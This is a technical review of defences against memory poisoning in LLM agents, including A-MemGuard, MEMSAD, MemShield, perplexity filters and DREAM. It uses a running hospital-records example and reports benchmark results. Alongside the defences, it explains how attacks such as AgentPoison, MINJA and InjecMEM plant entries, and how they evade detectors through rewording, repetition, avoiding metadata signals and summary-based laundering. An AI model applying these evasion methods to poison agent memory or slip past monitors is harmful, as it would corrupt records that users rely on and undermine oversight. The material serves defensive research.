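In *A-MemGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed looking for the bad entry before the agent acts, whereas tracing and repair begin after something has gone wrong. Their defence compares what each retrieved entry would lead the agent to do, and needs neither an evaluator nor a user complaint. They released the study in autumn 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

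A-MemGuard has two parts. The first applies a form of outlier detection to the reasoning that an entry leads to, rather than to the entry's text. The second records detected errors as lessons in a separate memory, which keeps information that deletion would discard.

### From retrieved entries to a lesson

Suppose that the nurse's request for patient 114's prescriptions retrieves four entries, as in most of the experiments. Three record earlier requests that found the chart in file 114, and the fourth is the false note about file 141. The defence has five steps:

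1. Work out what each entry suggests. A language model receives the request with one entry at a time, writes the answer that follows from it, and reduces the answer to a chain of linked items, such as "patient 114 → has chart in → file 141".
2. Compare the chains. A judging model decides which ones are consistent with the request and with one another. Three chains lead to file 114, so it rejects the one that leads to file 141.
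3. Answer the request without the rejected entry.
4. Save a lesson, which is a short description of the error, based on the rejected chain.
5. Consult the lessons before later actions. The agent sees the relevant ones under a heading that calls them a critical warning, with an instruction not to repeat the mistakes.

To find relevant lessons, the system first retrieves memories similar to the new request. It then takes the action recorded in each one, such as a piece of code, and looks for lessons attached to other memories with similar actions. The system can therefore retrieve a lesson from a request about one patient when it handles a request about another.

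Wei and colleagues call the rejected chains failures, but no task has failed at this point. The only evidence against the note is that it conflicts with the other entries.

The method assumes that harmful entries lead to recognisably different reasoning. To test this, Wei and colleagues extracted the relations between people, places and objects from safe and harmful agent interactions in 17 kinds of task. On average, less than 1% of the relations appeared in both groups. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can word the same relation in many ways, so two random halves of the safe interactions might also have shared few relations.

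### The score and the threshold

In its general form, the defence gives each chain a score for how far it diverges from the whole set, and flags the chain if

score > τ,

where τ is a threshold. One version computes an embedding e of each chain and the average ē of all the embeddings. The score is then the cosine distance between them:

score = 1 − cos(e, ē).

Wei and colleagues tried this version on a hospital records agent with five thresholds between 0.01 and 0.5. The attack still succeeded at least 72% of the time, and lower thresholds did not reliably help. They also tried clustering, which flags chains that don't belong to any dense group. At its strictest setting, clustering cut attack success to 19%, but the agent answered only 42% of legitimate questions correctly.

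The main experiments therefore use no numerical threshold. The judging model summarises the chains as a consensus plan and then gives a yes-or-no verdict on each chain. Under the prompt in the study's appendix, the model also assesses whether each chain is safe, so it could in principle reject a dangerous chain that most of the entries support.

### What the reduction of over 95% refers to

Wei and colleagues tested the defence against AgentPoison, in which the attacker writes entries directly into the memory store. They used the hospital records agent EHRAgent and a general question-answering agent, and ran each on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B with two retrieval methods, DPR and REALM. The table shows percentages without and with A-MemGuard.

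| Model and retrieval method | Planted entries retrieved, EHRAgent | Whole attack succeeds, EHRAgent | Planted entries retrieved, question answering | Whole attack succeeds, question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100 → 2 | 100 → 36 | 20 → 2 | 36 → 23 |
| Llama, DPR | 100 → 2 | 100 → 36 | 38 → 0 | 48 → 43 |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100 → 2 | 100 → 13 | 25 → 6 | 28 → 18 |
| Llama, REALM | 100 → 0 | 100 → 6 | 32 → 18 | 54 → 34 |

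According to the study's abstract, A-MemGuard cuts attack success "by over 95%". That figure matches the first column of results, which compares how often EHRAgent retrieved planted entries with and without the defence. The whole attack's success rate fell by 64% to 94% for EHRAgent and by only 11% to 36% for the question-answering agent.

The whole attack succeeded more often than the agent retrieved planted entries, which is odd. The measure of overall success may also count tasks that went wrong for other reasons. In one configuration without a defence, EHRAgent adopted the attacker's plan in 9% of tasks, yet the whole attack counted as successful in 100% of tasks.

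The three baselines did worse on EHRAgent, where none of them brought the success rate of the whole attack below 72%. One used a language model to edit suspicious content out of memories, another was a small trained classifier, and the third filtered out text to which a language model assigned a low probability. The classifier was a weak baseline because it read only the first 25 tokens (words or word pieces) of each entry.

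A second experiment used MINJA on general-knowledge questions. A-MemGuard lowered average attack success from 66.7% to 25.6% with GPT-4o-mini and from 63.3% to 23.3% with Llama, a relative reduction of a little over 60% in each case. The baselines left average attack success between 57% and 69%. Protection varied by topic, and for one of the nine topics GPT-4o-mini's rate fell only from 80% to 70%.

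On benign questions, A-MemGuard had the highest accuracy of the four defences in every configuration. Its accuracy ranged from 14 points above that of the same agent with no defence to 12 points below. The largest drop was from 83.0% to 71.3%, for EHRAgent with GPT-4o-mini and DPR.

### Which parts do the work

Wei and colleagues removed parts of the defence from EHRAgent with Llama and DPR.

| Version | Planted entries retrieved | Whole attack succeeds | Accuracy on honest questions |
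|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2% | 36% | 64% |
| Without the safety question | 6% | 38% | 58% |
| Without lessons | 5% | 41% | 38% |
| Without comparison or lessons | 41% | 71% | 45% |

The comparison provides most of the protection. In this test, the lessons made little difference to attack success, and the gap between 36% and 41% may be only two questions, because most of the EHRAgent percentages are multiples of 1/47. The lessons were more useful for preventing ordinary mistakes, since accuracy on honest questions was 26 points higher with them.

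Retrieving more entries also helped. As the number rose from two to eight, the success rate of the whole attack fell from 42% to 4%, and accuracy rose from 47% to 66%. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues found the opposite in an agent without this defence, because retrieving more entries brought more planted ones into the context. When the agent compares entries, retrieving more can also strengthen the majority formed by legitimate ones.

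Accuracy rose from 34% with two lessons per request to 64% with four, then fell to 47% with eight. Wei and colleagues suggest that too many warnings distract the model.

### Weaker results in later tests

Other researchers have since tested A-MemGuard as a baseline for their own defences. In *SAFE-Mem*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran it on MPBench. They also measured accuracy when there was no attack, using LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. The table again shows percentages without and with A-MemGuard.

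| Model | Attack success, MPBench | Accuracy, LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 26.7 → 13.1 | 50.2 → 38.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.8 → 41.0 | 39.5 → 38.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.9 → 7.1 | 50.4 → 19.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 41.1 → 18.7 | 44.2 → 20.1 |

The defence cut attack success by about half on two models and by much less on GPT-4o-mini, one of the models in the original study. It also cut accuracy on ordinary conversations by more than half on two models. A likely reason is that a question about a conversation often depends on a single remark. The other retrieved entries concern different things, so the entry with the answer can look like an outlier.

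*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* repeated the AgentPoison test with GPT-5.4-mini. With A-MemGuard, the whole attack still succeeded in 65% of cases on one set of hospital records, but in 12% on another. Under the same defence, MINJA succeeded in 14% and 0% of cases on the two sets of records, but in 69% against a question-answering agent. With Claude Haiku 4.5, MINJA succeeded in at most 3% of cases on each of the three tasks. The protection therefore depends heavily on the model and the task.

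### When three of five entries are false

A-MemGuard relies on most of the retrieved entries being accurate. Suppose the agent retrieves five entries for the nurse's request, and only the note about file 141 is false. Four reasoning chains lead to file 114, so the judge rejects the fifth. The agent correctly opens file 114, and the recorded lesson is to avoid file 141.

Suppose that three entries are false: the original note, the record of the nurse's earlier request, and a summary based on both. The majority leads to file 141, so the judge rejects the two correct records, the agent opens the wrong file, and the system saves a lesson warning against the right one. This is worse than having no defence, because an unprotected agent would at least have seen the two correct records.

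The embedding version of the score shows how the verdict flips. Suppose chains leading to the same file have identical embeddings and the cosine between the two groups is 0.6.

| False entries among five | Score of honest chains | Score of false chains | Flagged at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.27 | The false entry |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.15 | Both false entries |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.07 | Both honest entries |
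| 4 | 0.27 | 0.01 | The honest entry |

A-MemGuard's comparison depends on the majority among the retrieved entries, not across the whole store. Even if 99% of a store's entries are accurate, a query about patient 114 can still return three false ones. This can happen without an attacker, since all three could come from one typing error. Agreement is good evidence only when the entries have independent sources, and A-MemGuard's comparison doesn't check where they came from.

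Li and colleagues tested repetition by giving the agent several rewordings of the same false content. With GPT-4o-mini and A-MemGuard, the attack succeeded 36.0% of the time with three rewordings and 68.1% with five. The agent retrieved four entries at a time, so five rewordings could fill all four places and leave no honest entry for comparison.

*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) adapted A-MemGuard for an agent that turns records of past experience into a written policy. In one test, where typically three of the four records were forged, the defence lowered attack success only from 66.2% to 63.9%. In another, every record was genuine but the selection favoured the wrong conclusion, and attack success rose slightly, from 68.9% to 69.9%. The adapted defence also skips the comparison when there is only one record, a problem a hospital agent would face with a new patient who has a single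 entry.

An honest majority can also lose if answers are compared by exact wording. *SMSR* (2026) describes votes in which the honest answers are all phrased differently and count as separate options, so a smaller number of matching false answers can win. A-MemGuard's judge should be less vulnerable because it compares meaning.

### The honest exception

If the only correct entry differs from the rest, the comparison still rejects it. Suppose the hospital really has moved patient 114's chart to file 141. A new note records the move, while four older entries still point to file 114. The comparison rejects the new note because it differs from the older entries, which is also why it rejected the false one.

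Outdated memories are likely to outnumber current ones in stores that never retire old facts. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) found that A-MEM, which has no expiry, retrieved needed facts more often than any other system tested but also had the highest rate of outdated facts, at 30.4%.

Time decay could help by giving older entries less influence on the comparison. With a half-life of 30 days, four entries that are 60 days old would together weigh as much as one new note. But a newly planted false note would get the same advantage, so checking the hospital's index of files would be safer.

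A-MemGuard can also reject honest memories when nothing has changed. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, which has four memories, the judge rejected both a planted instruction and an honest memory that was related to the question but didn't answer it directly. In Li and colleagues' test of EHRAgent against MINJA, A-MemGuard removed 39.3% of the memories retrieved for honest questions. Some of these may have been planted, but a share that large probably included many useful records.

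### How a true entry becomes a false lesson

A wrong rejection can have lasting effects because the system turns it into a lesson. Suppose four old entries record that a patient took penicillin, and a new one records an allergic reaction to it. Four chains would then support prescribing penicillin and one would oppose it. The judge may still keep the allergy record because of the safety question. If it doesn't, the system could save a lesson that treats avoiding penicillin as a mistake.

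The false lesson may then do more harm than an ordinary false entry, because the agent sees it as a critical warning and the search by similar actions can retrieve it for other patients. Zhang and colleagues' puzzle-solving agent also drew a false rule from failures, but those failures were real, whereas A-MemGuard can write a lesson about a correct entry that has never caused a failure.

If the system saved a lesson for every rejection, the 39.3% removal rate would produce about 1.6 lessons for each honest question that retrieved four entries, and many of them could be false. It would be safer to treat new lessons as provisional until a later result or a trusted record confirms them. Wei and colleagues' implementation stores each lesson with the entry that prompted it, which would help a reviewer withdraw a false lesson and restore the entry.

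Two later systems have features that could help. *MemGuard* (2026), which is unrelated to A-MemGuard, also keeps guidance on avoiding past failures. It records a verifier's confidence in each experience and retires records that are stale or conflicting. *Membrane* (2026), a safety filter for incoming requests, stores each harmful example with a similar harmless one so that it doesn't reject everything resembling a past attack. A hospital could likewise store a warning about a false change of file alongside an example of a genuine one.

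### Objections about cost and split memory

A-MemGuard needs extra model calls for every request that uses memory. If the model derives each chain separately and judges them all together, it makes one extra call per retrieved entry plus one for the judgement, so four entries require five. Wei and colleagues report that token use on EHRAgent rose from about 3,600 to 7,800, slightly less than with the memory-editing baseline. They consider the added security worth the increase.

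*MEMSAD* (2026) proposes checking entries once, before storage. It objects that A-MemGuard adds work to every request, and that this work grows with the number of entries retrieved. The objection is stronger because A-MemGuard protected best when it retrieved eight entries, the setting that requires the most work. *MEMSAD* also suggests combining the two defences, which would add protection but still require A-MemGuard's extra work on every request.

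*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* raises the same objection about overhead and reports that A-MemGuard was slower in tests than the paper's own defence, DREAM. It also argues that the second memory takes extra storage, breaks the continuity of the agent's memory, leaves gaps in the agent's reasoning and lowers accuracy on honest tasks.

The evidence for this second objection is mixed. In their own tests, A-MemGuard raised accuracy compared with no defence in seven of twelve comparisons and lowered it in five. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, removing the lesson memory lowered accuracy, the opposite of what the objection predicts. The losses on LoCoMo could come from the comparison step, which withholds useful entries whether or not the system keeps lessons.

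The ICML abstract of *A-MemGuard* repeats that the defence has "a minimal utility cost" and addresses neither objection. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* appeared only in October 2026, after the conference.

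## Flagging unusual entries by content and by origin: MEMSAD and MemShield

A-MemGuard needs several model calls for every request. Outlier detection takes less computation when it measures a single property of each entry, such as its position in embedding space or its creation time. Whether it finds poisoned entries depends mostly on which property it measures.

*MEMSAD* (May 2026) compared four tests on a store of 1,000 entries. Two measured how far a new entry's embedding lies from those of honest entries. The other two, including MEMSAD itself, measured how close it is to past user requests. The table shows how often a randomly chosen poisoned entry looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would give 50%. InjecMEM is an attack that plants its entries in a single interaction.

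| Property measured | AgentPoison | MINJA | InjecMEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre of the honest entries | 42.0% | 69.4% | 45.2% |
| Distance from the ten nearest honest entries | 53.3% | 78.6% | 53.4% |
| Closeness to past requests (energy score) | 94.5% | 96.9% | 69.8% |
| Closeness to past requests (MEMSAD) | 100.0% | 91.4% | 81.6% |

Distance from other entries was a poor way to identify poisoned ones because honest memories vary so much. At its working threshold, the first test flagged every poisoned entry but also 96.4% of the honest ones. Retrieval frequency is another possible signal, but Tan and colleagues found that deleting the most frequently retrieved entries only partly reduced attack success.

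### How MEMSAD scores a new entry

A poisoned entry has to resemble the victim's request, or the agent won't retrieve it. MEMSAD treats that resemblance as the warning sign. Before the system stores a new entry c, MEMSAD compares its embedding with the embeddings of m recent requests, q₁ to qₘ. The basic score is the highest cosine similarity. The version in most of the experiments averages the highest similarity with the mean:

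score(c) = ½ × max cos(c, qᵢ) + ½ × mean cos(c, qᵢ)

The maximum is meant to catch entries aimed at one request, and the mean to catch entries aimed at many. MEMSAD also scores a sample of known honest entries, calculates their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and rejects the new entry if

score(c) > μ + κσ,

where a lower κ makes the test stricter.

Suppose the honest entries have a mean score of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.07. With κ = 2, the threshold is 0.47. The history contains five requests, including one about patient 114's chart. The false note about file 141 has similarities of 0.78, 0.30, 0.25, 0.22 and 0.20 to these requests. The maximum is 0.78 and the mean is 0.35, so the note scores 0.565 and MEMSAD rejects it. A note about the staff car park, with a maximum of 0.40 and a mean of 0.20, scores 0.30 and goes into the store.

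A correct note that patient 114's chart is in file 114 would have almost the same embedding as the false one, so MEMSAD would probably reject it too. The score measures relevance to past requests, and that relevance makes a memory useful. MEMSAD can therefore help only where poisoned entries match requests more closely than good memories do.

### Why hiding an entry lowers its rank

Suppose an attacker gradually adjusts an entry's embedding to bring its score below the detection threshold. MEMSAD's basic score and the retrieval system both use the cosine between the entry and the closest request, so every small change that lowers the score also makes the entry less similar to that request and less likely to reach the model. *MEMSAD* proves this, and also proves that a detector whose score doesn't rise steadily with similarity leaves some gradual way for an entry to reach a high rank undetected.

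The study derives a guarantee from this. MEMSAD is certain to detect a poisoned entry if the entry's similarity to the victim's request exceeds every honest reference entry's similarity to that request by more than κσ plus the error in estimating the threshold.

The guarantee holds only if the embedding varies smoothly and has a fixed length. The history must also already contain the victim's request, or one with the same embedding, which is hard to meet in a hospital where staff keep asking about new patients. That request must also be typical of the history, so a colluding user can break the guarantee by filling the history with odd requests.

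The proof for the averaged score, which the experiments used, has a gap. It assumes that the maximum and the mean don't conflict too strongly, and concludes that any small change that lowers the average of the two also lowers the maximum. That doesn't follow, because even if the maximum and the mean usually move together, some changes can lower their average while raising the maximum. The strict result therefore covers only the basic score.

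### What MEMSAD detected

The main test used 1,000 synthetic entries, such as reminders, preferences and facts, plus 5 to 15 poisoned entries per attack. With κ = 2, MEMSAD detected none of the AgentPoison entries, 40% of MINJA's and 20% of InjecMEM's. It flagged no honest entries in 20 trials of 1,000 each. These detection rates are much lower than the percentages in the first table because an entry can look more suspicious than most honest ones and still fall below the threshold.

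AgentPoison's entries are meant to match requests that contain a particular piece of text, the trigger, and they don't resemble ordinary requests. MEMSAD's detection rate for these entries rose from 0% to 100% when the request history included triggered requests. A defender doesn't normally know the trigger, which limits the practical use of this result. Triggered requests might enter the history once the attack is under way, but MEMSAD checks entries only before storage, and the harmful ones would usually be stored by then.

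The study varied κ in a smaller store of 200 entries. At κ = 1, MEMSAD caught all of MINJA's entries and 80% of InjecMEM's, but wrongly flagged 10% of honest ones. At κ = 3, it flagged no honest entries, but caught only 80% of MINJA's and none of InjecMEM's. Detection also depended on the embedding model, with the rate for InjecMEM ranging from 0% to 100% across six models.

The choice of calibration requests mattered even more. In a separate test, MEMSAD flagged 9% to 14% of honest entries when the calibration requests came from the same field as the real ones. It flagged 37% when half of them came from that field, and 95% when they were random. Honest entries have little in common with random requests, so they score low during calibration and the threshold is set too low. Almost every useful entry then exceeds it once real requests arrive. A hospital would have to calibrate MEMSAD on its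 own requests and recalibrate whenever its work changed.

Partial detection may also achieve little in a shared store. The study simulated 20 agents that sometimes saved poisoned content again after retrieving it. With κ = 2, MEMSAD missed four of the five original poisoned entries, and the poison reached every agent as quickly as without a defence. The number of new copies fell only from 23 to 18. With κ = 1 the poison didn't spread, but that setting flagged 10% of honest entries in the smaller store.

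### Rewording and the limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers gradual changes to an embedding, but text changes one word at a time, and a reworded entry can have almost the same embedding as the original. *MEMSAD* tested an attacker who knew the threshold and reworded entries without changing their meaning. The reworded entries evaded detection in 80% to 100% of cases, with no measurable loss of retrieval.

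The study's main result is that 80% of MINJA's reworded entries escaped MEMSAD, but a later table shows MEMSAD detecting 80% of them. The study also states that these entries still met the condition for certain detection, which can't be true if most escaped. The tests may have been calibrated differently, so the exact rate is uncertain. The weakness still follows from the mathematics, because rewording that barely changes an entry's embedding also barely changes its rank.

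An extended version, MEMSAD+, also flags entries whose letter patterns differ from those of honest entries. This raised detection of InjecMEM from 20% to 60%, and from 0% to 40% after rewording. Results for MINJA did not change. The comparison doesn't include a false positive rate for the extra check.

### The combined detector's perfect score

*MEMSAD* also reports a combined detector that caught every poisoned entry from all three attacks and flagged no legitimate ones. The table shows its result alongside those of the separate checks. The watermark is a statistical pattern that the system adds to the wording of legitimate entries so it can reject entries that lack it. The probe check compares each entry with 16 standard questions.

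| Check | AgentPoison detected | MINJA detected | InjecMEM detected | Honest entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Text rules | 60% | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Probe check | 100% | 7% | 60% | 1% |
| MEMSAD | 0% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Combined | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The main text describes the combined detector as a weighted vote. The watermark has a weight of 0.50, the text rules 0.20 and the probe check 0.30, and the detector flags an entry if the total is above 0.50. If each check votes yes or no, the watermark alone reaches only 0.50, so the text rules or the probe check would also have to flag the entry. Those two checks caught 40% and 7% of MINJA's entries, so the vote could catch at most 47%.

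According to the appendix, the difference arose because the detector in the experiments didn't use the weighted vote. It flagged an entry if the watermark, MEMSAD or the probe check flagged it. The appendix withdraws the weighted version.

Under that rule, the watermark is enough for a perfect detection rate. But according to the study, watermarking fails when the agent saves entries automatically, which is how MINJA gets its entries stored. The appendix therefore attributes the perfect result against MINJA to MEMSAD, but MEMSAD caught only 40% of MINJA's entries and the probe check caught 7%. Without the watermark, the combined detector could again catch no more than 47%.

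The false positive rate of 0% is also inconsistent, because a detector that flags whatever any of its parts flags must flag at least the 1% of honest entries that the probe check flags. The appendix allows for up to 4%. The perfect detection rate is therefore plausible only where a developer controls every route into the store and can keep the watermark off an attacker's entries.

### Filters for improbable text

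Another common test measures how surprising an entry's text is to a language model. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens of the text, each based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n).

A perplexity of 100 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely tokens. Garbled text has higher perplexity than fluent text, so the filter rejects entries above a threshold.

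In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such a filter against two older attacks and their own new one, which produces more natural sentences. The last column shows the agent's accuracy on honest requests during the new attack.

| Highest perplexity allowed | AgentPoison succeeds | MINJA succeeds | New attack succeeds | Accuracy on honest requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0% | 4% | 40% | 71% |
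| 100 | 0% | 8% | 66% | 78% |
| 150 | 17% | 28% | 87% | 85% |
| 200 | 39% | 36% | 88% | 86% |

The strictest filter stopped AgentPoison entirely and nearly stopped MINJA, but the new attack still succeeded 40% of the time. Accuracy was 15 points lower than with the loosest filter, because the strictest one also discarded legitimate entries with unusual wording.

An unrelated benchmark, also called *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), ran 1,227 cases on ten models with a range of defences and found a worse trade-off.

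| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 94.4% |
| Perplexity | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| Novelty compared with trusted entries | 43.4% | 94.0% |
| Perplexity, novelty and change of subject | 30.5% | 93.2% |
| Lower rank for less trusted sources | 52.4% | 94.0% |
| Novelty, contradiction check and source ranking | 10.7% | 93.8% |

The perplexity filter barely reduced attack success and cut the agent's accuracy by a third. Agents' legitimate notes are full of web addresses, server names, code and settings, to which a language model assigns low probability. The poisoned entries were mostly ordinary sentences. In a hospital, the filter would easily pass a poisoned entry such as "Patient 114's chart is in file 141" but might reject a correct list of drug codes and doses.

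Combining tests worked much better. However, the novelty and contradiction checks automatically admit the background entries that the tasks depend on, so the high accuracy in the last row doesn't show how many honest updates the checks would reject later. Gao and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a control that rejects every update. It cut attack success to 3.7%, but when a task depended on a new honest entry, accuracy fell to 2.2%.

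A language model that reads each entry for meaning can do better than a perplexity filter, depending on how obvious the poison is. In the *MEMSAD* experiments, GPT-4o-mini identified every poisoned entry without a false alarm, but those entries contained overt commands. The model took about 1.2 seconds per entry, roughly 1,000 times as long as MEMSAD. *MemMorph* (2026) used fluent entries that looked like normal task records. An auditor model lowered attack success by 23.7 points, but the attack still worked on more than half of the tasks. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) used plain false statements, and its content screen rejected none of the 360.

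### MemShield: shared writers, times and contexts

A false statement may read exactly like a true one, but its origin can still be unusual. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026), a defence presented at an ICML workshop, checks whether the entries retrieved for a request appear to come from one coordinated source, which A-MemGuard doesn't do.

MemShield calculates three numbers for each batch of k retrieved entries, all between 0 and 1:

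- Burst of writing: the share of pairs whose writing times are close together.
- Shared writers: 1 minus the number of different writers divided by k.
- Shared context: the largest share of entries with the same context label, such as one session.

In the MemShield example, a request retrieves four entries. One account wrote three of them within four seconds in a single session, and the fourth is an older encyclopaedia definition. The first number is 0.50 because three of the six possible pairs are close in time. The second is 1 − 2/4 = 0.50 because the four entries have two writers. The third is 0.75 because three of the four entries come from the same session. MemShield weights these numbers and converts them into a score of 0.91. About 95% of legitimate batches score below the threshold of 0.78, so MemShield flags this batch without reading any text.

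Legitimate work can produce the same pattern. Suppose a nurse admits a new patient and saves four correct facts within a few minutes. Every pair of entries is close in time, and all four come from the same writer and session, so the three numbers are 1.00, 0.75 and 1.00. Each is higher than in the poisoned example, so MemShield would flag this batch too, and it flags a batch as a whole. If the system withheld everything in a flagged batch, the agent would have no information about the new patient. In the researchers' example, it would lose the encyclopaedia definition along with the poison.

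If the metadata are inconclusive, a language model reads each entry separately, along with its writer, time and context, and estimates the probability that the entry is malicious. MemShield takes the highest of these probabilities as the batch's score and compares it with a second threshold.

### How calibration limits false alarms

MemShield sets the judge's threshold by conformal calibration, which uses the ranks of honest scores rather than their mean and standard deviation. Suppose the hospital has judge scores for 99 honest batches and wants to flag at most 5% of future honest batches. It sorts the scores and uses the 95th smallest as the threshold.

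If a new honest batch comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It can exceed the threshold only if it ranks 96th to 100th, which has a probability of 5 in 100. Ties can only lower that probability. This holds for any distribution of scores, however good or bad the judge is.

The share of honest scores above MEMSAD's threshold, μ + κσ, depends more on the shape of their distribution. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them exceed the threshold when κ = 2. For other distributions, the share could be as high as 1/(1 + κ²), or 20% for the same κ.

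The conformal bound holds only if future honest batches resemble those in the calibration set. If the hospital opens a new ward whose notes have a different style, or replaces the judging model, scores may all be higher and the 5% limit no longer applies. The limit is also an average over many possible calibration sets. With any one set of 99 scores, the true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from about 2% to 10%.

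The bound also limits only false alarms, not missed attacks. When Mistral-7B was the judge, it gave honest entries probabilities close to 1, so calibration set the threshold at 1.0. No score can exceed 1.0, so the judge met the bound by never flagging anything.

### MemShield's results

Deshmukh, Das and Kiran tested all 48 combinations of four models, three retrieval methods and four public datasets. Each combination had 60 poisoned batches and 30 honest ones. The table shows the averages for each model.

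| Model | Detected by judge alone | Detected by metadata alone | Detected by MemShield | Honest batches flagged by MemShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31% | 99% | 99% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 99% | 99% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% | 99% | 99% | 9.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 99% | 99% | 6.4% |

The metadata check accounted for nearly all the detections. Adding the judge did not raise the detection rate and probably caused extra false alarms. The judge could not flag anything with Mistral-7B, so that model's 6.4% false-alarm rate must come from the metadata check alone. The rate was between 9.4% and 12.2% with the other models.

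Deshmukh and Das state in the abstract of *MemShield* that the results are within the conformal bound of about 8.2%, calculated from a 5% target and 30 calibration scores (0.05 + 1/31). But the average false positive rate in the workshop slides is 9.6%, and 23 of the 48 combinations exceeded 10%. One reason is that the bound applies only to the judge, while the metadata check adds its own false alarms. Thirty honest batches are also too few for a reliable estimate, and Deshmukh and colleagues recommend recalibrating with at least 200.

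MemShield made 67.8% fewer calls to the judge than a system that judges every entry. The reduction was this large because two-thirds of the test batches contained poison, and the metadata check flagged nearly all of those without calling the judge. Honest batches that pass the metadata check still go to the judge. If 1% of batches were poisoned and the metadata check flagged 6% of honest ones, the check would flag only about 7% of all batches, and the hospital would still need the judge for the other 93%.

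Detection also depends on how coordinated the attack is. MemShield caught 73% of batches with two poisoned entries, 93% with three and all of those with four or more. It caught 73% of attacks that avoided the shared-writer signal, 87% of those that avoided the burst signal and 47% of those that avoided all three signals.

MemShield looks for coordination between entries, so a single poisoned entry, such as the note about file 141, is outside its scope. Even after the error has spread to the record of the nurse's request and a later summary, MemShield would probably not flag the three false entries, because they come from different sessions and may be weeks apart.

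### When an entry's origin is misleading

Other uses of metadata have the same problem as MemShield's burst signal. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) built a detector that looks in an agent's tool logs for a memory retrieval followed by an outgoing message. An attack that uses memory to leak data often has to leave this trace, but a hospital agent also leaves it when it looks up a doctor's address and emails a report. In tests with 13 models, the detector flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of honest sessions. If 1% of sessions were attacks, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real.

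Checking the recipient didn't solve this, because a rule against unfamiliar outside addresses flagged all 129 legitimate business emails in one test. Combining the two signals still flagged 45%. Leong concludes that the trace shows a precondition for an attack, not malice. The detector also misses retrievals that the surrounding software performs without a logged tool call. MEMSAD doesn't have this limitation because it reads embeddings instead of logs.

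Ranking entries by the trustworthiness of their source can exclude honest information. In *Utility Under Attack*, entries from untrusted sources lost 0.245 points, more than half of the 0.45 points an entry could earn for similarity. When the evidence the agent needed was labelled untrusted, none of it reached the model in 120 questions, and accuracy fell to about 4%. *Utility Under Attack* suggests reserving a limited number of places in the context for untrusted entries instead of lowering their scores, but did not build or test this.

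Origin labels must also stay correct when the agent rewrites an entry. If it summarises an outsider's claim, the new entry may appear to come from the agent. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tested attacks that used summaries, repetition or apparent confirmation to make harmful content look more trustworthy. The attacks succeeded 68% of the time against a system that scores content for trust and 47% of the time against one that records what each entry was derived from. The paper's defence ties an entry's authority to its original source and checks that authority before the agent acts. It stopped all the attacks and allowed every legitimate action in the test. The check takes about a millionth of a second because it needs no language model.

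## Letting suspicious memories fade: DREAM

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* proposes DREAM, a defence that combines a memory entry's age, past results and unusual properties. Entries lose weight as they age, and those that an outlier test marks as suspicious lose it faster, though good results on later tasks protect them. DREAM doesn't delete suspicious entries, but an agent rarely retrieves those with low weight.

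DREAM stands for Dynamic Reactivation for Engram Attenuation in Memory. An engram is the trace that a memory leaves in the brain. The design draws on research suggesting that a faint reminder can weaken an unwanted memory. In DREAM, the reminder is a small random change to an entry's embedding.

### One cycle of the defence

Each entry has a weight w between 0 and 1, and the agent ranks entries by

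w × cos(q, e),

where q is the embedding of the request and e that of the entry. A poisoned entry with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.1 scores 0.09. It loses to an almost unrelated honest entry with a similarity of 0.3 and full weight.

Between tasks, DREAM goes through the whole store in repeated cycles. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Add noise. DREAM adds a random number to each component of e, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The result is a noisy copy, ẽ.
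2. Score the entry. The score R is the sum of three terms, x + p + g, explained below.
3. Compare the score with the rest of the store. DREAM flags the entry if R is below the store's mean score minus η standard deviations. The experiments used η = 0.8.
4. Update the suspicion score s, which runs from 0 to 1. For a flagged entry, s rises by the distance between R and the mean. For any other entry, s halves.
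5. Update the weight. If DREAM did not flag the entry and its protection score c is above 0.5, the entry regains a fixed share of its lost weight. Otherwise DREAM multiplies w by e^(−λ), where e is the base of natural logarithms and

λ = λ₀ × (1 + k × s) × (1 − c).

Here λ₀ is the basic rate of decay and k sets how much suspicion speeds it up.

The three terms of R are

- x = cos(ẽ, e), the similarity between the noisy copy and the original;
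- p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − cos(ẽ, m)) / 0.05)), where m is the average of all embeddings in the store;
- g = exp(2(x − 1)).

The researchers call these geometric stability, competitive retrieval probability and semantic coherence. They expect noise to disturb poisoned entries more than honest ones, which would give poisoned entries a lower R.

### How fast entries lose weight

With λ₀ = 0.1 and k = 5, a fully suspicious entry with no record of use has λ = 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, so after five cycles it keeps e^(−3), or about 5%, of its weight. An unused entry under no suspicion has λ = 0.1 and keeps about 37% of its weight after ten cycles. Because the rule weakens unused entries even when they aren't suspicious, it also acts as decay by age.

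The settings in the experiments are much harsher. The table shows the remaining weight of entries with no record of use.

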